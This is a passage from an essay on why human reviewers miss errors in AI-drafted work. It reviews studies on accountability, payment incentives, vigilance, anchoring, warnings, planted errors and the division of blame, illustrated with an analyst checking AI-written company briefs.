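If complacency is the only reason that unaccountable people accept errors, no direct path should remain once the model includes complacency, so its absence isn't a problem in itself. But the estimates also give little sign of a strong overall link between feeling unaccountable and accepting errors. For the post that promised free shipping, the direct path ran in the opposite direction to the indirect one and was about twice as large, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Adding the two, which is only roughly right for this type of model, suggests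 that people who felt less accountable were, if anything, slightly less likely to accept that post.

Le and Kunz have good evidence that feeling unaccountable is associated with complacency, and that complacency is associated with accepting errors. They have not yet shown that making Ruth justify her work to Colin would reduce the number of wrong briefs that reach clients.

All 160 participants in Study 1B worked in retail. Their years of experience were not significantly related to complacency, but people who felt readier to use AI were more likely to accept the false summary. One extra point on the readiness scale roughly doubled the odds.

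Study 2 distinguished complacency from overreliance, by which Le and Kunz mean deferring to an AI system because one believes it knows better. Felt accountability predicted complacency but not overreliance. That makes sense, because having to answer to a manager gives people no new information about how good the AI is. However, the difference between the two indirect paths narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that accountability affects them differently is not conclusive.

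### Busy reviewers and shared work

Study 3 varied how hard the job was and how busy the reviewer was. Participants read either a detailed five-step refund procedure or a simplified one. They also read that they had either several urgent tasks waiting or only a few requests and no pressing deadlines.

Felt accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the procedure was complicated and the reviewer was busy. Under those conditions, reviewers who felt one point less accountable were 0.37 points more complacent. In the other three combinations, the difference was between 0 and 0.14 points and was not significant. Perhaps everyone can manage a simple check when they have time, but when people can't do everything, they first drop the tasks they don't expect to answer for. Watching a reviewer on a quiet day would therefore reveal little about their incentives.

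In Study 4, some participants read that their scheduling work at a clinic was part of a team's work and that errors could disrupt the whole operation. Others read that they worked alone and that errors would have little impact. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when they belonged to a team, but complacency made no difference among those working alone. Telling people that a mistake would hurt their colleagues evidently didn't make up for the presence of colleagues who might catch it. Le and Kunz measured willingness to check, though, and people don't always do what they say they will.

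### Outcome accountability against process accountability

In Study 5, Le and Kunz varied the standard by which the company would judge the reviewer. Under process accountability, participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedure for warranty claims, regardless of the result. Under outcome accountability, it would judge them on results, including the customer's satisfaction and the company's interests.

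Under process accountability, each point of complacency added 0.43 points to a score for errors of commission, the tendency to trust incorrect output. This link disappeared under outcome accountability. Le and Kunz conclude that process accountability can create an illusion of diligence, where employees mistake following the steps for judging the content, and they recommend that managers hold people accountable for outcomes.

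That recommendation goes further than the result. The experiment shows that outcome accountability weakened the link between complacency and errors, not that it reduced errors overall. For a person of average complacency, the choice between the two standards made no significant difference. Outcome accountability might therefore help only firms whose reviewers are unusually complacent.

Kupfer and colleagues cite older research (Doney and Armstrong, 1995; Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) which found that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide (process accountability), but not when they are responsible for the result. They use this to explain why the legal duty in their own experiment failed to increase checking. The explanation doesn't fit very well, because they had also told the group given this duty to expect questions about their reasoning, which sounds more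 like process accountability.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, since "process" covers two different demands. In Study 5, it meant following a procedure regardless of the result, which a reviewer can do without thinking about the claim. A reviewer who has to explain how they reached a judgment must do more than follow the steps. Ruth can tick a box marked "verified" without opening the filing, but to explain how she knows that Calder's revenue was £371 million, she has to look at the page that reports it.

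Outcome accountability is also harder to establish outside an experiment. The participants in Study 5 could imagine an angry customer, but Ruth never hears about most of her errors.

### Paying for accuracy

Money is the simplest stake to vary, because a researcher can state its size exactly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States for a task much like Ruth's. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

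Half the workers were offered an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. They were no more accurate than the other half. This is weak evidence against incentives in general, because a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from the bonus, and catching one more error earned nothing unless it moved the worker into the top 10%.

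Another reason the bonus didn't help, Beck and colleagues suggest, is that many workers were already doing their best and the task was too hard. Workers caught 82% of errors that consisted of wrong digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, such as the wrong year. But they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count, and a bonus can't help people apply a rule they don't understand. The Calder error, however, is of the wrong-cell type. Workers missed nearly one in four of those, so there was plenty of room for more care, but the bonus didn't produce it.

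The experiment also tested the effect of making objections take extra work. Some workers who marked a figure as incorrect had to type in the right one, while others could move on. Those who had to supply a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, which is why their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

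The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was right. A score that counts both types of mistake equally hides the problem. In the example from the previous section, a missed error loses 600 minutes, while a false alarm loses only the time it takes to look up the figure again. A firm that asks Ruth to correct whatever she flags may therefore be getting fewer false alarms in exchange for more missed errors. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

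Workers handled the later tables the same way whether the AI's figures in the first three were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues had expected those first tables to leave a lasting impression. The result is surprising because a written warning about errors did increase checking in Kupfer's experiment. But workers could learn from the three wrong figures only if they recognised them as wrong.

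Workers' existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance better. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on those attitudes a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This agrees with Le and Kunz's finding that retail workers were more likely to accept a false summary if they felt ready to use AI. Neither team tried to change people's attitudes, so it is not known whether making an enthusiast more sceptical would have the same effect.

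### Penalties and "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a payment scheme that penalized each wrong answer separately. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong and gave some participants access to its advice.

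Without money at stake, access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. Their share fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment, and from 44% to 3% when it was repeated. In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined in each group.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
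|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Money did improve the accuracy of people with AI advice. With money at stake in Study 3, they asked for the advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. The improvement was similar in Study 2 and in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically. Since the advice was equally bad either way, people must have followed it less when money was at stake.

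Participants still followed the AI advice far too much. In Study 3, those with both AI advice and money at stake got 16% of the answers right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. That works out at a loss of 6 cents per question, though declining every question would have cost them nothing. Participants without AI advice lost about half a cent per question.

The penalty may have been too small to make participants more careful, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know what effect larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation would have. A simpler explanation is that participants had no particular reason to think the AI was nearly always wrong. In Study 2, which measured confidence, people with AI advice and no money at stake averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people with neither advice nor money at stake. Someone who believes an answer is probably right should give it whether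 or not errors are penalized. In the checking model, a larger stake likewise has little effect on a reviewer who is convinced that the draft contains no errors.

The wording and timing of the penalty also seem to matter. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and the payments had no significant effect on how often people declined. In Study 3, they repeated the rule beside every question, and the effect was significant. They had also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminder may not explain the whole difference.

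Unlike reviewers, the participants in these experiments had no filing to compare the answer with, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked for another source. They measured how willing participants were to leave a gap instead of repeating an unsupported answer. Ruth needs the same willingness when she can't find one of the draft's figures in the filing. She should mark the figure as unverified, but she is less likely to do so if a plausible number is already on the page.

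### Answerable for what, to whom and when

For an employer, the most useful finding is still Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's, that accountability helps only when people have to answer for accuracy or for the work as a whole. Their study had students watching gauges, and experiments with AI-written text haven't yet confirmed the finding by directly comparing error rates. But it fits the rest of the evidence better than the view that any form of accountability works. Telling Ruth in general terms that she is "responsible for the output" resembles the legal notice in Kupfer's experiment, which had no detectable effect. Asking her to show where each figure came from is more promising, especially if Colin also tells her which mistakes the drafting model tends to make.

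Ruth should know before she opens the draft that she will have to justify her review. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises the 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock as finding that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before making their decision and did not know the audience they would have to justify it to. With a known audience, people can shift towards the view they expect it to hold. Colin chose the Calder draft, and if Ruth thinks he is pleased with it, having to justify herself to him might make her less inclined to object.

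Wilkins concedes that people at work generally know their audience. Having a randomly chosen colleague audit the brief would be a reasonable substitute for an unknown audience, because Ruth could not guess in advance whom she had to satisfy.

Accountability may affect a reviewer's behavior even when the person she answers to isn't in the room. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner, without a researcher acting as an authority figure. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared significantly different amounts, although they rated themselves about equally prepared to justify their decisions. The game didn't test whether people catch errors, and the difference may not be due to the interview alone, because the second group also believed their data would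 go unrecorded.

How long these effects last is unknown. Wilkins notes that most experiments on accountability have been short, and that an effect that fades quickly would need constant renewal. In the version of the flight simulation Skitka described for NASA, students spent a little over an hour on the main task. Ruth, by contrast, checks briefs all year, and by autumn she will know whether anyone ever asks her about them.

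## Why reviewers who care still miss errors

Suppose Colin gets the incentives right. Ruth knows that a colleague may audit any brief she signs, that she will have to show where each figure came from, and that she will face consequences for missing an error. She has strong reasons to find the £412 million mistake, but she might still miss it. A personal stake can make her spend more time and effort on the review, but it doesn't change how rarely errors turn up, how finished the draft looks, which number she sees first, or whether she has the knowledge and documents she needs.

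### Watching for rare errors

People monitoring for a rare signal are more likely to miss it as it gets rarer and the watch gets longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this effect as well documented. It differs from choosing to spend less time on reliable drafts, as reviewers should under the checking model. When Ruth's vigilance fades, she spends the same time but finds fewer errors, which raises κ, the average time it takes to find an error.

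Reviewers' tendency to miss rare errors can cancel the benefit of a better drafting model. Suppose the firm's new model errs in 2% of briefs instead of 10%, and the rarity of errors doubles κ from 5 minutes to 10. Even if Ruth bears the full 600-minute loss from an escaped error, her best checking time falls to 1.7 minutes, and errors escape in 1.7% of briefs instead of 0.85%. The total time per brief, including losses from escaped errors, still falls from about 18 minutes to 12, but the firm's clients receive twice as many errors. The doubling of κ is an invented figure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues generally that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so highly accurate output can take more effort to verify, but it doesn't measure the effect.

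Skitka measured something close to it in the 1990s, in the first study of the NASA report. Eighty students flew the simulation on a personal computer, half of them with the automated aid. Over eight flights they had to respond to 100 events, six of which the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the gauges for everything.

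The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong and the other instruments could not. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the missed events but caused more mistakes elsewhere.

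Excessive trust is a poor explanation for these errors. When Skitka asked the students afterwards, they estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events, but it had actually announced 94%. In the checking model, people who overestimate the error rate check too much, but these students checked too little. Weak motivation may explain some of this, since they were taking part for course credit. Accountability reduced such errors in the later experiment with the same simulation.

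### Drafts that look finished

When people work carelessly, they usually leave signs, such as typos or a column that doesn't add up, and a reviewer who sees them can slow down. A language model's sentences read just as well when the figures in them are wrong, so the reviewer doesn't get that warning. In the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein argues that people who can't judge an answer's substance fall back on its fluency, structure and confidence.

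Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 programmers on code that looked finished. Each completed six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. The remaining two contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

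Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the 43 cases they missed. Rarity can't explain the misses, because four of the six tasks had faulty code. Some participants ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be repair time. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Managers who measure diligence by keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong people.

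Adding an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students a financial incentive to diagnose cases correctly with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right nine times in ten, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points. But the students would also accept more of the wrong advice, which makes explanations a poor choice where one missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

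Human review has done much better on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a literature review on clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, and a clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said. These two advantages probably explain much of the success, but reviewers of fluent AI writing don't have the first.

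### An answer already on the page

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the others that an AI system had.

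When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with 14% in the raw averages. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

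The label mattered less than the error that remained in both groups' grades. Any teacher could work out the fair grade from the list, yet nearly half of the three-point error remained even when teachers were told the suggested grade came from a colleague. No group graded the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may be ordinary disagreement about what four correct answers are worth.

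The teachers accepted AI's grading mistakes despite disliking AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. "Distrust didn’t make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The effect appeared strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

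Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' perceptions of the AI grader's ability and responsibility, with teachers taking strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation is tentative because the perceptions were measured after the teachers had chosen a grade, and the teachers still considered human graders more able overall. The teachers' only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, so they lost nothing by being wrong. They might correct a harsh grade more fully if the student were their own.

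### Edited messages that kept their errors

Doctors have shown the same weakness with AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

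At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something but left the error in. An edit in the record therefore doesn't show that the reviewer checked the text.

The researchers suggested that a plausible answer stops people from considering other diagnoses. This fits the ketoacidosis case, in which only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem. A doctor who reads only the parent's message has to work out what is wrong with the child, but one who also has a sensible-sounding reply about stomach viruses can check whether it reads well instead. The researchers also suggested that the doctors' vigilance had dropped because most drafts were fine, but this explanation fits less well because more than one draft in five contained a serious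 error.

These patients were invented, and doctors may take more care with real ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Clinicians therefore probably don't send drafts unread as a routine, but the finding doesn't show how many errors remain after editing.

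### Missing knowledge and missing sources

Every doctor in the simulation could be expected to know the signs of a blood clot, but in other work the reviewer may not know enough to recognise the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating work to AI is no substitute for being able to do the work. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The pattern does agree with Beck's experiment, in which workers caught most wrong digits but few errors that took knowledge of the emissions rules to spot.

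A single case in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* is also consistent with it. One AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft deleted the passage, and the least experienced one left it in.

General knowledge isn't enough to check a specific fact. Training in accountancy wouldn't tell Ruth what Calder earned this year, so she needs the filing. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, while an AI system's predictions did not on average. If that carries over to Ruth, the firm would gain more by giving her the filing than by adding a second opinion.

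To catch an omission, a reviewer needs both the knowledge to realise that something is missing and the source in which to find it. Omissions are common: *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Not every omission matters, though. In the discharge study, 58% of the notes that physicians wrote by hand left out the same items as the AI drafts. The loan disclosure on page 84 of Calder's filing does matter, and Ruth will find it only if she reads the filing for what the brief should contain, instead of just looking up the figures already in the brief.

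### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommendation appeared above each image. It was wrong on ten of the 60 images, always those with the same narrow majority. The table shows how often people misclassified these images.

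| Experiment | What the warned group read | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 30% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | Same as in Experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The warnings added only a sentence or two of reading, and in Experiment 1 they did not make people noticeably worse on images where the AI was right. But the benefit is unreliable. Experiment 3 repeated the general warning from Experiment 2, and this time it made no significant difference while people were using the AI. In Experiment 1, emphasising the errors seemed to work better than emphasising the successes, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

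People may already know what the warning tells them. In Experiment 1, participants who received no information followed many of the AI's wrong recommendations, even though they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They didn't apply this knowledge when judging individual images.

In the NASA report's second study, Skitka told some students about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 among students told only that they could verify the aid. Neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly improved results. None of the instructions reduced omissions.

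Colin would therefore do better to tell Ruth that the drafting model sometimes takes figures from last year's column than to put "AI can make mistakes" at the top of every draft. Megalokonomou similarly argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their judgment is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea, so its effect is not yet known.

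### Judging before seeing the draft

If the draft anchors Ruth, she could form her own view before opening it. She would read the filing and write down the company's revenue, profit, debts and biggest risk. Procedures that make people think before or while they receive AI help are called cognitive forcing functions.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a group that classified images without AI help misclassified only 4% of those for which the other groups saw a wrong AI recommendation. The other groups misclassified 32% and 35% of them. People could do the task well when they hadn't seen a wrong answer. But nobody in the experiment judged first and then saw the AI's recommendation, so it doesn't show how many would have abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one.

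Some reviewers might make the opposite mistake and trust the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions, and people in the fact-checking experiment trusted their own information too much. Someone who has already written down an answer may defend it even when the draft is right. The filing can settle a disagreement over a revenue figure, but there may be no such check for a diagnosis or a forecast.

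The procedure also takes time on every brief, including the correct ones. If it adds ten minutes, and preventing an escaped error saves a net 590 minutes, it breaks even if it prevents an error in about one brief in 59. A firm could reserve it for the few items where an error would do the most harm.

Reviewers may also find it harder to judge independently after using the same AI for a long time. When Vicente and Matute switched the AI off in Experiment 3, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the images it used to get wrong. Those who had been warned misclassified 15%, and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. An analyst who has checked hundreds of drafts that never mention loan covenants might stop looking for them in the filings.

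### Planted errors

Colin could also plant errors in some drafts, record whether Ruth catches them, and restore the correct text before anything goes to a client. If the drafting model errs in 1% of briefs and Colin plants an error in another 5%, about one brief in 17 will contain an error when Ruth reviews it, instead of one in 100. At ten minutes per repair, the planted errors add at most half a minute per brief on average, plus Colin's time.

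Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that planted errors would have to be frequent. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if alertness fades that fast, one planted error a month would do little. Overall, programmers caught about the same share of silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

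The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice could explain some of this improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. The study was also a single laboratory session, so it can't show whether planted errors would keep an analyst alert for a year.

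Planted errors can also measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, whether or not they affect the reviewer's attention. If Ruth finds 14 of 20 planted errors, Colin can estimate that she catches 70% of errors of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. At one planted error per 20 briefs, even this rough estimate requires 400 briefs.

The estimate applies only to the kinds of error Colin can plant. He can easily swap two revenue figures, but a realistic omission is harder to create. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Colin also has to make sure he removes any planted errors Ruth misses, so that they don't end up in the finished work.

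### Cheaper checks

Reviewing a draft can cancel out the time saved by generating it. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details in drafted messages can give doctors more editing to do. Making each check quicker should preserve more of the time saved and, in the checking model, also reduce the number of errors that escape.

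A tool that makes checking easier may save reviewers time without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Faster checking is still useful, but the extra confidence is a drawback if it leads people to stop checking too soon.

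Automatic tests can make an error impossible to overlook, as they did for the programmers whose code failed visibly. A passing test is less informative, since the silent defects all passed and most went unnoticed. For Ruth, a program that compares every figure in the draft with the current year's column would find the £412 million error in seconds but miss the loan on page 84.

A second AI model could look for omissions, but Fox and colleagues found that such models are poor at noticing them. They gave AI checkers pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, and had them score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the checkers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

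Rewording the question didn't produce usable detection, but it helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Of the two versions, the one better at finding omissions flagged 37% of the notes that had one and 6% of the complete notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the checker would flag 37 of them and about 56 complete notes, and would miss the other 63 incomplete notes. A clinician who assumed an unflagged note was complete would be making an error of omission, this time by relying on the checker.

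Ruth could use the same method by hand, listing from the filing what a brief on Calder should cover and then looking for each item in the draft. Fox and colleagues tested the method on AI models, not on people, so we don't yet know how many more omissions Ruth would catch or how long the list would take her.

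## How responsibility for a check is divided, shifted and lost

Even if Colin writes a £2,000 penalty for missed errors into the firm's handbook, Ruth may still have almost no incentive to check the Calder brief carefully. She may rely on a second reviewer to catch what she misses, or expect Colin to go easy on her because the drafting model made the mistake. The firm may also blame her for errors she had no time or means to find, in which case the penalty hurts her without improving the briefs.

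### A second checker

If two people each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both. But people often feel less responsible when others share a duty (diffusion of responsibility), and they may put in less effort as a result (social loafing). Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching in groups for brief flashes on a computer screen made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone.

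In the second study of the NASA report, Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce automation errors in the flight simulation. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

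Adding a second person did not significantly change either kind of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If students working alone missed about 1.85 events, pairs who watched independently should have missed only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large.

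The multiplications also took up the co-pilots' attention, so they weren't necessarily loafing. Both students also read the same announcements on the same screen, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. Two analysts who start from the same fluent draft have that problem even if both work hard. But loafing is also plausible in text review, since Le and Kunz found that complacent people were less willing to check when they worked in a team.

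People can also hand responsibility to the machine. In Skitka's first study, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). The study had only 39 students, and Skitka asked them about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been excusing mistakes they already knew about.

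In the checking model, adding a second reviewer can let more errors reach clients, even when nobody is lazy. Ruth's stake is 120 minutes if every error she misses goes to the client. Suppose a second analyst, Owen, catches half the errors in whatever she passes and quietly fixes them. Ruth now loses only 60 minutes on average for each error she leaves in a draft, and at that stake her best choice is to sign without checking. The errors in 10% of drafts then all reach Owen, he catches half, and 5% of briefs go out wrong, compared with 4.5% when Ruth worked alone.

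Colin can reverse this by having Owen record what he finds and then asking Ruth about it, which makes Owen's review an audit of hers. He could also give them separate jobs, with Ruth signing for the figures and Owen for anything the draft leaves out, so that neither could assume the other had done the work.

### When an AI adviser shares the blame

Ruth's stake also depends on how harshly people treat her once they trace an error to her. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured such reactions with real money. They asked 60 people to choose between taking 100 points for themselves and taking 60 while a carbon-offset charity got 40. Most first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the options. Another 633 people in the United States then decided how much to punish each kind of choice. They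 could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the chooser.

| Advice before a selfish choice | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 points | 4.33 points |
| To be generous | 6.21 points | 6.03 points |

People who chose selfishly without any advice received a punishment of 5.41 points. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a person or an AI had written it. The reduction was small relative to the variation among punishers (a little under a fifth of a standard deviation), but the sample was large enough to establish it clearly.

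If Colin cut Ruth's penalty by a fifth because an AI wrote the draft, her stake would fall from 120 minutes to 96. She would check each brief for 2.7 minutes instead of 3.9, and errors would get through in 5.8% of briefs instead of 4.5%. This extrapolates a long way from the experiment, where people punished deliberate selfishness rather than a missed error.

Going against advice carried a small penalty. Generous people drew slightly more punishment if a person had advised them to be selfish (2.24 points) than if they had received no advice (1.92). If reviewers face a similar penalty, Ruth has a reason to leave a doubtful sentence alone, because she might expect more sympathy for passing the model's mistake than for replacing a correct figure with a wrong one.

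*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary published by MIT, describes scenarios in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which a decision appeared racially biased. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, by about the same amount as when a human adviser had. They did so even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields.

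In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. The standardised effects ranged from small (0.24) to fairly large (0.71). Participants gave higher ratings even when asked to imagine being that human member. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions.

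These results are easier to reconcile because the studies made different comparisons. Leib and colleagues compared people who had an adviser with people who had none, and found that those with an adviser were punished less, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues gave everyone a partner, and found that less responsibility shifted to an AI partner than to a human one. When asked directly, Leib's participants also assigned slightly less responsibility to AI advisers than to human ones, but this didn't affect how much they spent on punishment. Ruth might therefore be blamed a little less because the model wrote the draft, though probably no less than if a junior colleague had written it.

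Blaming an AI achieves little. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked two groups of 200 people about bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but they assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present duties and future conduct. Those kinds matter most for Ruth's next brief, because penalties such as a lost bonus do not apply to a drafting model.

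### Blamed for a failure they could not prevent

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The blame protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the cockpit had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude before they suddenly had to do it.

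Ruth would be in a similar position if the firm allowed her three minutes per brief. Under the checking model, she would catch 45% of the errors, and 5.5% of briefs would go out wrong. A penalty of £10,000 wouldn't change that, because she would already be using all the time she had. If Colin dismissed her, her replacement would let through the same share.

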